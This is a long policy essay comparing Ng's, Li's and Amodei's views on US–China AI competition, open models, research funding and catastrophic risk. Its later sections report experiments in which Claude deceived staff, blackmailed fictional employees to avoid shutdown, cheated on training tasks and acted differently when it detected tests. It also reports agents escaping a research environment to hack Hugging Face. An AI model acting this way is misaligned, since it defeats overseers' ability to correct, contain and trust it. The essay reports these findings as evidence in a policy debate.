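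Ng and Amodei also disagree about how much a lead matters. Ng said that a slight advantage separates gold from silver in a sprint, but that AI has no finish line, and a better position brings a proportionate gain in growth and national power. Amodei thinks a lead could be decisive. If gains are proportionate, a country that falls behind can recover, and years of wide adoption count for a lot. In Amodei's view, having the best model during a few critical years matters much more, even if that model has few users abroad.

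### Chip controls, visas and Chinese researchers

Ng commented on American chip controls in four letters between January 2025 and June 2026, each time on their side effects. In January 2025 he wrote that the embargo had helped push DeepSeek to find more efficient ways to train on Nvidia's export-compliant H800. The resulting model took less than $6 million of computation to train, excluding research costs. Ng still expected demand for computation to grow over the long term with practically no ceiling, which is close to Amodei's view.

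In July 2025 Ng wrote that US chip export controls had given Huawei and other Chinese companies a strong incentive to develop their own technology. Huawei was trying to match a 72-chip Nvidia system by linking 384 weaker chips. Ng compared this with China's car industry, which struggled to compete on petrol engines and then leapt ahead with electric vehicles, though he left open whether Huawei's approach would work. He also worried that if China learned to make its own advanced chips while the United States still depended on TSMC, a blockade of Taiwan or a war there would damage American AI more than Chinese AI.

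In January 2026 Ng listed the AI Diffusion Rule among the actions that had made allies wary of American technology. That June he wrote that Chinese chipmaking had progressed slowly for decades, but that China's efforts "kicked into high gear" after the United States limited its access.

Ng criticises the controls in these remarks, but in the four letters he never calls for repealing the limits on chips for China or says which limits he would keep. An unsigned article in The Batch (2025) went further that December, saying that American policy had "backfired". That is the newsletter's judgement, and Ng's letter in the same issue is about learning to build software. Ng's point about incentives also does not refute Amodei's main argument, since Amodei accepts that China will eventually catch up in chips but thinks this will happen too late to matter.

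Ng has been much more explicit about visas. In June 2020, in *Why We Need H1-B Visas*, he opposed the suspension of the main American visa for skilled workers, many of whom he described as his friends, students and collaborators. In June 2025, after the US government had paused new student visa interviews and begun cancelling existing visas, he returned to the subject in *High-Skilled Immigration and International Students Are Good For the U.S.* Ng was born in Britain and first came to the United States as a teenager on a student visa. He argued that skilled people accomplish more in places such as Silicon Valley, where they can easily find one another, so keeping them out would slow innovation worldwide as well as in America. He also thought the policy was unkind. One student he spoke to had cancelled a trip to present a paper abroad for fear of not being let back in.

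In that letter Ng listed China's Thousand Talents Plan alongside British, French and other programmes for attracting skilled people, and called such efforts a good move for the countries making them. He did not discuss Chinese students or researchers separately, so it is unclear from the letter whether he would accept any security restrictions on them.

### Allies and the Fable 5 shutdown

In *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (late January 2026), Ng applied his reasoning about incentives to friendly countries. He argued that they had learned from several years of American actions not to depend on the United States. In 2022, sanctions on Russian banks had also shut off ordinary customers' credit cards. The Diffusion Rule had threatened allies' access to chips. The Trump administration had then imposed tariffs on allies, threatened to take over Greenland and enforced immigration law harshly.

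Many governments therefore wanted "sovereign AI", or access to AI without relying on foreign powers. Ng thought complete independence was impractical, because there are no good substitutes for chips designed in America and made in Taiwan, and much of the necessary energy equipment comes from China. He recommended open source as the cheapest way to stay near the frontier. Governments already use Linux, a free operating system, without worrying that another country will take it away. Chinese open models were gaining users for the same reason. The United Arab Emirates had just released an open reasoning model, K2 Think, and India, France and South Korea were among the countries developing their own models. Ng regretted the loss of trust among democracies but hoped it might lead to more competition.

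Five months later, the US government gave allies a much stronger reason to worry. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Prospect. The official reason was that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the more powerful Mythos tools. Anthropic responded by switching Fable off for all customers worldwide. The government dropped the restrictions less than three weeks later.

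Ng opposed the order in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026). He expected other countries to invest more in alternatives, as China had with chips and the United States had with rare earth minerals after Beijing threatened its supply. He acknowledged that training frontier models is hard and that these countries might not succeed.

The shutdown is good evidence that foreign customers who rely on a closed American model are exposed to decisions in Washington. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the British government was assessing how much losing access to such models would harm the country, partly because of the June order. The shutdown is weaker evidence that allies will switch to open models in large numbers, because a government that wants the most capable system still has few suppliers.

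The episode also creates a difficulty for Amodei, who sees an American company's ability to refuse service as a safeguard. Ng thinks this ability drives customers towards open models. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, most of the world runs on American AI, which requires other governments to trust that Washington will not repeat what it did in June.

### The White House order of June 2026

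Ng accepts some measures aimed at frontier models. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Trump signed an executive order at the start of June 2026 that set up a voluntary system for evaluating these models and giving the government early access to them. Prospect reports that the order asks companies to give a new cybersecurity clearinghouse 30 days to review a model. Ng wrote in The Batch that the order was a close call but a "reasonable compromise" between encouraging AI and protecting security.

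Ng was responding to Mythos, which can find software vulnerabilities. He argued that such tools favour defenders in the long run, because defenders can repair the flaws they find. Until then, attackers with large resources, including governments, might exploit flaws that defenders have not had the time or money to look for. Ng thought this danger was real and wanted to keep the period as short as possible. In 2023 he had wanted governments to regulate only applications, so supporting early government access to the models themselves is a real concession, even if the access is voluntary.

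Ng still worried more about too much regulation than too little. Many American states require people who braid hair commercially to complete hundreds of hours of training to guard against a very small risk of lice or infection. Ng would rather leave hair braiding unregulated than have such rules, and he thought the same would often be true of AI. The analogy is a fair argument against rules that do more harm than they prevent, but it offers little guidance on a model like Mythos, where Ng himself thought the risk was serious enough to justify some action.

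His argument about the transition also raises a question about open weights that he did not address in that letter. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners first, which gave them a head start on repairing their software. When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers get them at the same time as defenders.

The following month Ng defended open models on security grounds. OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. According to Latent Space, Ng repeated a claim that an open-weight model had helped to contain the attack while a closed model had blocked essential forensic work. If the claim is accurate, defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can stop them from using, though attackers benefit from the same freedom.

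### Regulatory capture and Amodei's reply

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. In 2023 Ng wrote, without naming anyone, that some companies that did not want to compete with open source were exaggerating AI's risks, as were some nonprofits and individuals. He said this gave legislators an excuse to restrict open source. In January 2025 he accused several American companies of promoting hypothetical dangers, such as human extinction, for this purpose. In June 2026 he complained of attempts to make developers unreasonably liable when other people misuse their models. The next month, in The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*, he wrote that a few frontier laboratories were portraying open models as a source of cyberattacks and their own closed models as the defence.

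Ng criticised Anthropic by name in the letter on Fable 5 for restricting developers from using the model to build competing language models. At first the company secretly weakened the model's answers to people it detected doing such work. After protests it agreed to tell them, but kept the restriction. Ng accepted limits on hacking and biological weapons, but found the safety argument for this limit hollow because Anthropic had itself benefited from open research, including the paper in which his former team at Google described the transformer, the design behind modern language models. This is his most concrete example of a company using safety arguments to hinder competitors, but it concerns Anthropic's terms for its own product and is not direct evidence about its lobbying.

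Amodei has answered the charge, though in reply to people other than Ng. In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American models, led some US officials to consider restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, and Google and OpenAI signed later. Anthropic's refusal to sign led critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

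Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would shield American developers from competition, but wrote, "that has never been my goal". He also thought a ban would miss the main danger, since the model he feared most might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. He again called for measures on chips and distillation, and also asked for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

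Sacks repeated the accusation in August. According to Kahn, Amodei answered that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. He added that open models only partly reduce the concentration of power, because people still need computing power to train and run them.

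These exemptions are a good answer for start-ups and universities, but they do little for a large developer whose open models would be capable enough to require testing. Amodei thinks open models may be riskier because developers have trouble applying safeguards to them and cannot withdraw them after release. A regulator who agreed could approve a closed model but block an equally capable open one. Amodei wants the tests to settle whether the extra risk is real. Even without banning open models, his proposals could restrict the most capable ones, which matter most to Ng's argument about influence. Whether such a restriction would be justified depends on how dangerous the models are, and Anthropic's motives are not evidence of that.

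Amodei also disputes the general claim that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. Ng's argument in June was about software, which programmers can often repair within days, and it does not apply to biology.

In September 2026 some leading laboratories asked for help in slowing the AI race, and Amodei published his essay on pacing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the Trump administration saw a slowdown as a threat too, because China would not pause. Web searches found no response from Ng to these calls. The latest comment they found is from an interview that The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarised on 30 August. In it, he again accused a handful of large laboratories of spreading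 fear to obtain rules that favour them.

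## Li's case for open science and public research

Ng writes mostly about finished models and the businesses that build on them, while Li is more concerned with the research behind those models and who can afford to do it. She defends open science, the practice of publishing methods, data and results so that researchers anywhere can check and build on them. She also thinks the United States has neglected the universities that do much of this open research.

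### ImageNet and shared data

Li's best example is her own work on ImageNet. When she started it, computer vision researchers focused more on algorithms than on data. In *“I believe in humanity, not AI,” Fei-Fei Li Tells NextFin Founder* (Zhao, 2025), an interview for a Chinese business publisher, she explained why she thought data mattered just as much. Machine learning aims to produce programs that generalise, so a program that has learned to recognise cats must also recognise a cat in a new photograph. A complex model trained on few photographs tends to overfit, meaning that it fits their accidental details and then fails on new ones. With many more photographs, the accidental details matter less and the model can learn what cats have in common.

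Every team in the annual ImageNet contest worked with the same pictures, so anyone could check whether a new method was better. Outsiders could build on Li's data, as the Toronto team did in 2012 and Chinese researchers did later. In *Opening the Google AI China Center*, Li (2017) noted that Chinese researchers had made up most of the winning team in each of the previous three years.

ImageNet is only one case, and the Toronto team also depended on graphics chips. Li credits the later progress of language models to the huge amount of text on the internet, which nobody had collected for science. World Labs, the company she now runs, builds models of three-dimensional spaces, for which data are scarce. When Zhao asked how the company was getting around the shortage, Li declined to answer and agreed that this was a business secret. Her company therefore has the same commercial reason for secrecy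 that Ng sees in other American developers. If even Li keeps such secrets when she runs a company, open research probably needs institutions with no product to protect.

### Universities and the relay race

On the PBS interview programme *Firing Line* in May 2025, Li compared American innovation to a relay race. Universities and the public sector run first and do the basic science, then pass the baton to industry, and eventually everyone benefits. But she said universities had been "so drained of resources" that she was worried. They lacked chips, could rarely get the data they needed, and were losing many researchers to companies. She said companies depend on universities too, because most of their talent comes from academic programmes.

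That same week, Li told a San Francisco audience that almost all the "classic knowledge of AI" came from academic research (Jones, 2025, *Fei-Fei Li, ‘godmother of AI,’ points to risks of cuts*). Her claim covers only "classic" knowledge, and companies have done much of the basic research since. Google's researchers developed the transformer and published it, so companies can contribute to open science when it suits them. Li is concerned about resources and Ng about secrecy, but the two problems make each other worse. When people and chips move from universities that publish to companies that don't, less of the field's knowledge is available to everyone.

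In *AI is a tool, and its values are human values* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Li listed three public goods that come from the public sector: knowledge, trained people and trustworthy evaluation. To illustrate the third, she said most people don't know how ibuprofen works but trust it because public and private researchers have studied it. She wanted the public sector to evaluate AI in the same way, and said a lack of resources was already hampering her institute's comparisons of language models.

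This third good may be the most realistic one for universities to provide at the frontier. Few public programmes could afford to train a frontier model even once at the costs Amodei forecast. Testing a model costs far less, and an independent test is useful even if the university could never have built the model.

### Google's AI centre in Beijing

Li stated her belief in international science most clearly in December 2017, when she announced the Google AI China Center at an event in Shanghai. "I believe AI and its benefits have no borders," she wrote. She argued that a breakthrough in Silicon Valley, Beijing or anywhere else could improve life for the whole world. Her practical reason was that Google wanted the best researchers wherever they lived, and Chinese authors had contributed 43% of the content in the top 100 AI journals in 2015. The Beijing team would do basic research, publish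 its work and sponsor conferences.

Google's AI center in China was partly Li's idea. She proposed doing basic research in China to the chief executives of Google and Google Cloud, according to Pandaily's *Google Puts Female Scientists in Charge of New AI China Center*. In an interview with Xinhua, China's state news agency, a week after Google announced the center, she called for more AI cooperation between major countries (*Google AI chief scientist calls China an 'important country' for AI*, 2017).

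The timing drew criticism. Earlier that year, China's government had published a plan to lead the world in AI, and its police were installing facial recognition in many cities. MacroPolo's *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement* (2018) quotes Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, asking how Google would keep its research out of "China's security apparatus". MacroPolo, a research group on China's economy, expected Google to avoid selling products to the police but doubted that it could keep basic research from spreading, since researchers publish papers and change employers. fDi Intelligence's *Google investment boosts China's AI aspirations* mentioned a worry about the safety of Google's intellectual property. Li's announcement did not discuss surveillance or China's government.

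Google disbanded the centre after two years. In a note later added to Li's post, Google says it does no AI research in China, but gives no reason for the closure. Li had already left the company in September 2018. It is hard to treat the closure as evidence for or against her view without knowing why it happened.

### Public computing, research funding and visas

Li has long campaigned for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared facility that would give academic and non-profit researchers computing power, data and training. She served on its federal task force. By spring 2024 the National Science Foundation had started a pilot, and members of Congress had introduced a bill to establish the full version.

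In July 2026 Li and eight co-authors applied the idea to robotics in a brief, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026). It discusses world models, AI systems that represent an environment and predict how it will change when someone acts in it. To train them, developers need records of what robots and vehicles did and what happened next. They can't copy such records from the web, and companies that already operate many machines have a large advantage. The brief therefore asks the government to fund shared collections of these records through programmes such as NAIRR. The collections would play a role similar to ImageNet's in image recognition. The brief discloses that Li runs World Labs, which makes world models, and that her institute has received money from Nvidia and Google. World Labs could benefit from free public data, though its competitors could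 use the same data.

The brief also calls early leadership in world models "an urgent national security priority", partly because these models could make military drones and robots cheaper. Zhang and colleagues argue that the first country to deploy such systems may gain data and set standards that rivals find hard to displace. This is closer to Amodei's view of a lead than to Ng's, although the brief doesn't claim that the advantage would be decisive. It predicts, without offering a test, that countries with strong public programmes in simulation, robotics and safety testing will outpace those that concentrate only on frontier models.

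Li also argues for federal research funding. In a 2026 interview with *Scientific American*, she called the United States the most vibrant country for scientific innovation but said federal investment in science had not grown for many years. AI research had become much more expensive, and its chips, data and people were concentrating in companies. She thought this was good for innovation now but unsustainable, because basic research leads to new industries and trains the people who will work in them.

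The country as a whole is not short of research money. *America's STEM Talent Pipelines Are Under Strain*, an article by Agarwal for an association of research universities, puts total US spending on research and development at about $1.009 trillion in 2024, or 3.4% of the economy, with businesses accounting for much of it. Li's argument depends on the claim that companies won't fund enough research whose benefits they can't keep for themselves. This is a standard economic argument for public funding, but it doesn't establish how much is enough, and Li gives no figure in that interview.

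Li agrees with Ng on visas. When she spoke in San Francisco in May 2025, the Trump administration had revoked thousands of student visas and was targeting billions of dollars in university grants. Jones reports that Li hoped her students could get work visas and a path to immigration, and that she criticised quotas that make it harder for people from certain countries to stay. If a country trains a researcher for six years and then refuses them a work visa, another country will benefit from the training it paid for.

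By 2026 Li was also emphasizing Americans' schooling. She told *Scientific American* that the country needed more home-grown talent because of geopolitics and limits on immigration, and that its schools were weak in mathematics. Enrolment figures support her concern about foreign students. International enrolment in science and engineering at US institutions fell by 9% between 2024 and 2025, according to *Washington Update*, the newsletter of FASEB, a federation of biology research societies. The main cause was a 24% fall in master's students from India, so the figures are little evidence of whether Chinese researchers are staying away.

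### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

The most detailed evidence about Chinese AI talent comes from Stanford's Hoover Institution and Li's institute. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers, using the institutions listed for them in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two more papers.

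| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Named researchers | 223 | 356 |
| Researchers with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Few of the researchers with American experience had stayed in the United States long. Of the 49 in the first study, 31 had spent only one year there. Nine had spent five years or more, and three of those still had an American affiliation. The 2026 update found 13 who had spent at least five years in the country, most of whom had also left. Time spent there did not predict whether researchers would stay. The researchers with American experience were also the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

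Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions fail to keep people they train, and that China can now train frontier researchers without American help. The evidence for the second conclusion is much stronger. The sample included only people who had worked on a DeepSeek paper, so it would leave out a Chinese student who stayed in California and joined OpenAI. The study therefore can't measure how many Chinese researchers the United States keeps.

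OpenAlex also seems to confuse some people who share a name. The American institutions in the first study include Pfizer, a fuel-cell manufacturer and a children's hospital, where DeepSeek engineers are unlikely to have worked. The study lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although published profiles describe an education and career in China. Errors like these exaggerate foreign experience, so the share of researchers trained entirely in China may be higher than the table shows. The opposite error is also possible, because a student who took an American degree without publishing anything could appear never to have left China.

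The findings both support and complicate Li's case. They suggest that keeping Chinese students out of American universities would not have prevented DeepSeek's success, because more than half of its researchers apparently never left China. The Hoover Institution adds that visa restrictions could speed up China's own training of researchers and reduce American influence. But a supporter of tighter restrictions could point to the highly cited researchers who learned in the United States and took their skills home. Li would make it easier for such people to stay. The study doesn't record why they left, so it can't show whether a work visa would have persuaded them to stay.

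### What Li has said about chips and China's government

Li takes no position on chip controls in her interviews with *Issues in Science and Technology*, *Firing Line*, Zhao or *Scientific American*. At the San Francisco event in May 2025, fellow speakers Jack Clark of Anthropic and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety discussed the controls, but Jones reports no comment from Li on the subject.

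Li comes closest to stating a position on export controls in the July 2026 brief she co-wrote. In it, Zhang and colleagues say that the controls are based on the assumption that computing power, and briefly model weights, are the decisive chokepoints. They add that an advantage in world models may also depend on data from the physical world and on deploying many machines, which the controls don't cover. They don't ask the government to keep, tighten or lift the controls. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025), which Zegart and Johnston wrote without Li, says that chip controls and spending on computing can't fully meet the challenge of Chinese talent, a position that is also compatible with keeping the controls.

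Her support for open science doesn't settle the question of chip controls either. A government could fund university laboratories, publish their results, admit Chinese students and still bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. Amodei supports strict chip controls and also welcomes Chinese researchers.

Li has also said little about China's government. On *Firing Line*, Margaret Hoover asked her whether it mattered that DeepSeek's advances had come from China. Li, who in 2017 had stressed that a breakthrough anywhere could help everyone, answered, "It matters what values we care about," and named dignity, agency and liberty. Hoover then quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that an American-led AI built on democratic values must prevail over an authoritarian one. Li replied that she "absolutely" believed democratic values were very important, but did not say that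 America must lead. When Hoover brought up the Chinese military's reported use of DeepSeek, Li said, without mentioning China, that she feared AI's harm to people in war.

Li has been more direct about what science needs, telling *Scientific American* that American democracy and freedom give scientists a stable environment to follow their curiosity for decades. The brief also warns that surveillance through world models is a particular concern under authoritarian governments, though it doesn't name China there. These remarks show a clear preference for democracy, but they don't go as far as Amodei's view that the Chinese Communist Party is the most dangerous actor in AI. Li has not endorsed his strategy for dealing with the party in any of these interviews.

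### Military and police uses of shared research

The strongest objection to Li's position is that a rival's army and police can also read openly published research. MacroPolo argued in 2018 that almost any advance in basic AI research is "dual-use", because a better neural network can help doctors find tumours but can also help identify dissidents on camera. The founders of four leading Chinese facial-recognition companies, including SenseTime and Yitu, had research experience at top American laboratories. The objection applies especially to Li's own field, computer vision, because surveillance cameras depend on its advances.

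Li accepts that AI can do serious harm. On *Firing Line* she said that as a former physics student she knew how technology could hurt people in war. She wants to encourage basic research and regulate products as they get closer to the public. She compared this with cars, where governments responded to fatal accidents by requiring seat belts and setting speed limits, not by shutting down Ford. This is a reasonable way to regulate products at home, but it doesn't constrain a foreign army, and neither does Ng's proposal to regulate applications. Li also told Zhao that people must control AI through laws, institutions and education, but that is little help when the government that writes the laws also uses AI for repression.

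In defense of engagement, MacroPolo argued that treating every researcher of Chinese origin as a security risk would be illegal and unreasonable, since most are just doing research. It also argued that faster progress could save many lives through safer cars and new drugs, and that China's security agencies already had the tools they needed for comprehensive surveillance, regardless of what Google did in Beijing.

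DeepSeek has shown how many capable researchers China can train at home. That may make the last reply seem stronger, but where people trained doesn't show how much they rely on foreign research. An engineer who has never left Hangzhou can still learn from a paper written in California, and the talent studies can't show how far China would fall behind if American scientists stopped publishing. American scientists would also lose something if China responded by closing its own research, because Chinese authors publish so much.

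The objection also applies more to some of Li's proposals than to others. The operators of a public computing facility can decide who gets time on it, and federal grants can go to American universities, but anyone can copy a published dataset. In their July 2026 brief, Zhang and colleagues ask for shared data on how robots act and praise open world-model weights, while warning that the technology could help less wealthy countries build autonomous weapons. They don't say whether foreign developers should have access to the data, or how the government could keep it from them while sharing it widely at home.

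## What each of them believes about catastrophic risk

Amodei, Ng and Li all accept that AI can hurt people. They disagree about how capable it will soon become and whether people could lose control of it. They also give different weight to two kinds of misuse: attacks that kill very large numbers of people, and tyranny that nobody can overthrow. A person can worry about one of these risks and not another, since someone who thinks AI will always obey its owner may fear a dictator's AI all the more.

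### Amodei on loss of control

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei considered whether powerful AI, which he thought might be only a year or two away, could turn on people. He disagreed with those who say this can't happen because developers train models to do what people ask. He argued that training a model is more like growing something than building it, and that training has already produced deception, blackmail and cheating that nobody intended.

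Amodei also rejects the argument that disaster is inevitable because a model trained to pursue many goals learns that power helps with nearly all of them, and so comes to seek power in everything it does. He thinks this wrongly assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among them.

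Amodei worries that if models are unpredictable, some of their strange behaviour will be persistent and some will be harmful, and that the combination could be disastrous in a very capable system. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by eliminating the other players, but his worry doesn't depend on any one scenario.

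Amodei's evidence comes from experiments. When Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil, Claude deceived Anthropic's employees and undermined their instructions. When researchers told it they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the decision. In a third experiment, they told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but made cheating possible. After cheating, it began to behave destructively in other ways too. Amodei says this was because it had decided it was a "bad person". The problem went away when the researchers instead told it to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the tasks.

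Amodei rejects the criticism that such experiments are artificial. He says that the cheating experiment used real training environments, and that developers may set similar traps by accident and notice them too late. Tests before release may also miss the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and a model behaved worse when researchers altered it internally so that it no longer treated a test as a test.

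These results are good evidence that training can produce harmful behaviour nobody asked for, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is. In the essay Amodei called the risk real, with "a measurable probability of happening", and thought humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully. In October 2023 he said on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. That range included misuse and conflict between countries as well as failures of the AI itself. At an Axios event in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Both figures are personal judgements, and neither separates loss of control from the other dangers.

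Some people who worry more than Amodei think he misrepresents them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that the argument about power doesn't require a single goal, because power is as useful to a system with a hundred goals. He is right about the argument, but this doesn't show that training will produce such a system. He also expects the humanlike quirks of current models to fade as capabilities improve, which nobody can yet test. Mowshowitz put the chance of powerful AI arriving by the end of 2027 at less than 10%, so his greater fear of losing control doesn't come from expecting it sooner.

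### Biological and cyber attacks

Amodei fears biological weapons more than any other tool that terrorists or disturbed individuals might get from AI. He argues that the people who can make them now are mostly highly trained scientists with careers to lose. Very few of these scientists want to kill strangers, but AI could give their skills to people who do. He imagines a model guiding an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months and correcting mistakes, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

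By mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company responded by adding a separate system that detects and blocks dangerous answers. For some models, this system accounts for almost 5% of running costs. Amodei thinks other barriers are weak. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied material containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

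Amodei takes most seriously the objection that people who want to commit mass murder may not use the opportunity. They may lack patience, fear infecting themselves or prefer other kinds of violence. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible. But he thinks the risk over several years and millions of users is serious, because a rare motive "only has to materialize once". His argument is plausible, though its weakest part is the assumption about how many people have such a motive and would persist, which tests of a model can't measure.

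Amodei worries less about cyberattacks as a cause of mass death. Criminals and states already use AI to carry them out, but the attacks are less likely to kill people, and he thinks defenders have a better chance of keeping up. After Anthropic tested Mythos in the spring, he wrote in June that AI's risks to computer security had arrived. He believed biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after.

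His view of regulation changed along with this assessment. In January he wanted to start with laws that make developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* called this gradual approach dangerously naive given his own timeline. California had taken almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass such a law, and Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away.

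By June Amodei wanted binding rules. He compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He based his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration. It called for independent tests for cyber risks, biological risks, loss of control and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. He added that the most powerful systems might later resemble nuclear materials that could be made into a weapon, and so threaten humanity as a whole. That might require stricter rules, but he didn't want to write them before the danger was clearer.

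Amodei's own evidence weakens the comparison with aviation. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, which aeroplanes don't do, so a certificate for a model is less reliable than one for an aeroplane until testers can deal with this.

### Ng's reasons for doubt

Ng has doubted these dangers for more than a decade. In 2015, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #5*, he compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the worry was premature, since people would have to reach Mars before they could overpopulate it.

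Ng returned to the subject in June 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted other risks, including bias, lost jobs and the concentration of power, but expected AI to save many lives through better healthcare and safer cars. He also worried that attention to extinction risk would distract regulators from data privacy and competition law.

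Out of respect for some of the signatories, Ng promised to talk to people who disagreed with him. He and Hinton discussed the need for AI researchers to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had on global warming, according to Analytics India Magazine. Ng later reported in The Batch that some of the people he consulted feared a terrorist with an AI-designed disease, while others feared that AI might destroy humanity inadvertently, as people have destroyed other species. He found these arguments vague. He wrote that they came down to the claim that it could happen, which he couldn't disprove, just as he couldn't prove that radio signals from Earth wouldn't attract hostile aliens.

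Asking for a mechanism is reasonable, and many warnings in 2023 didn't offer one. Amodei's account of biological weapons offers one for mass death, though perhaps not for extinction. Loss of control is harder to describe in advance, but researchers can produce small versions of it in a laboratory, which they can't do with hostile aliens.

In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, from December 2023, Ng described testing whether GPT-4 would wipe out humanity to reduce carbon emissions. He gave it access to a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, then asked it to reduce emissions. It never used the command, however he worded the request. Ng concluded that leading models were already quite safe against accidental harm.

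This was evidence about GPT-4, which could do little without a person directing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly describes the models of 2023 as too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. The two men's assessments of the 2023 models are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, and they differ mainly over how much has changed since.

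Ng sees other incentives to exaggerate AI's dangers besides regulatory capture. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter for Halloween 2024, he wrote that frightening claims attract attention and investors, and that someone who has made a few feels bound to keep going. He cautioned that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that the substance of an argument matters more. By that standard, his remarks about incentives matter little. They also apply to him, because he runs AI Fund, an investment fund whose companies would benefit from light regulation.

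Ng's concern about the harm done by fear is more substantial. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023), he worried that talk of extinction was driving young people away from the field. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), he compared AI to nuclear power. He argued that exaggerated fears held back reactor construction, and that millions of people died early from the air pollution of other power sources. If AI can cure diseases, delaying it also leads to deaths, and Amodei agrees with this. The comparison is less helpful for deciding how much delay is worthwhile, because that depends on how bad the worst accident could be, and Ng doesn't think an AI accident could come close to causing extinction.

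Ng's timeline gives him another reason to be calm. In 2026, Briefly's *Andrew Ng says AGI is decades away* reported his view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, won't arrive for decades. Amodei's powerful AI would be more capable than that, so on Ng's timeline it is at least as distant. The article also mentions a survey by the consultancy PwC in which 56% of chief executives reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI in the past year. The survey measures what businesses have gained from AI, which can lag well behind what AI can do. According to Amodei, AI could barely write a coherent line of code in 2022, but by 2026 it was writing most of the code at leading AI companies. This doesn't prove that AGI is near, but it makes a confident forecast of decades harder to defend.

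Ng is less dismissive of deliberate misuse. He finds AI-enabled warfare alarming and wants models to refuse requests for detailed instructions on how to harm people. He has not said how likely he thinks a biological attack is.

### Li, SB 1047 and the California report

Li shares some of Ng's impatience with talk of extinction. She told *The Guardian* in November 2023 that she was more concerned about risks that are "here and now", and at a conference in 2024 she said she didn't know what AGI meant. In February 2025, before an international AI summit in Paris, she wrote in the *Financial Times* that policy should rest on "science, not science fiction". She argued that governments should deal with AI as it is, not with visions of utopia or apocalypse, and pointed out that chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness.

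By then she had helped oppose the most ambitious American attempt to regulate catastrophic risk. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and to be able to shut a model down. In *Fortune* that August, Li argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for misuse they couldn't foresee. She thought that the shutdown requirement would make companies reluctant to publish models that universities need, and that the bill didn't address harms such as bias and fake images.

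Supporters replied that legislators had narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies of a model under the developer's control. That answered part of Li's concern, but a company might still have kept a model private to avoid liability for what other people did with it. Li was objecting to the design of the bill, and someone could accept all her arguments and still think that AI might kill millions of people.

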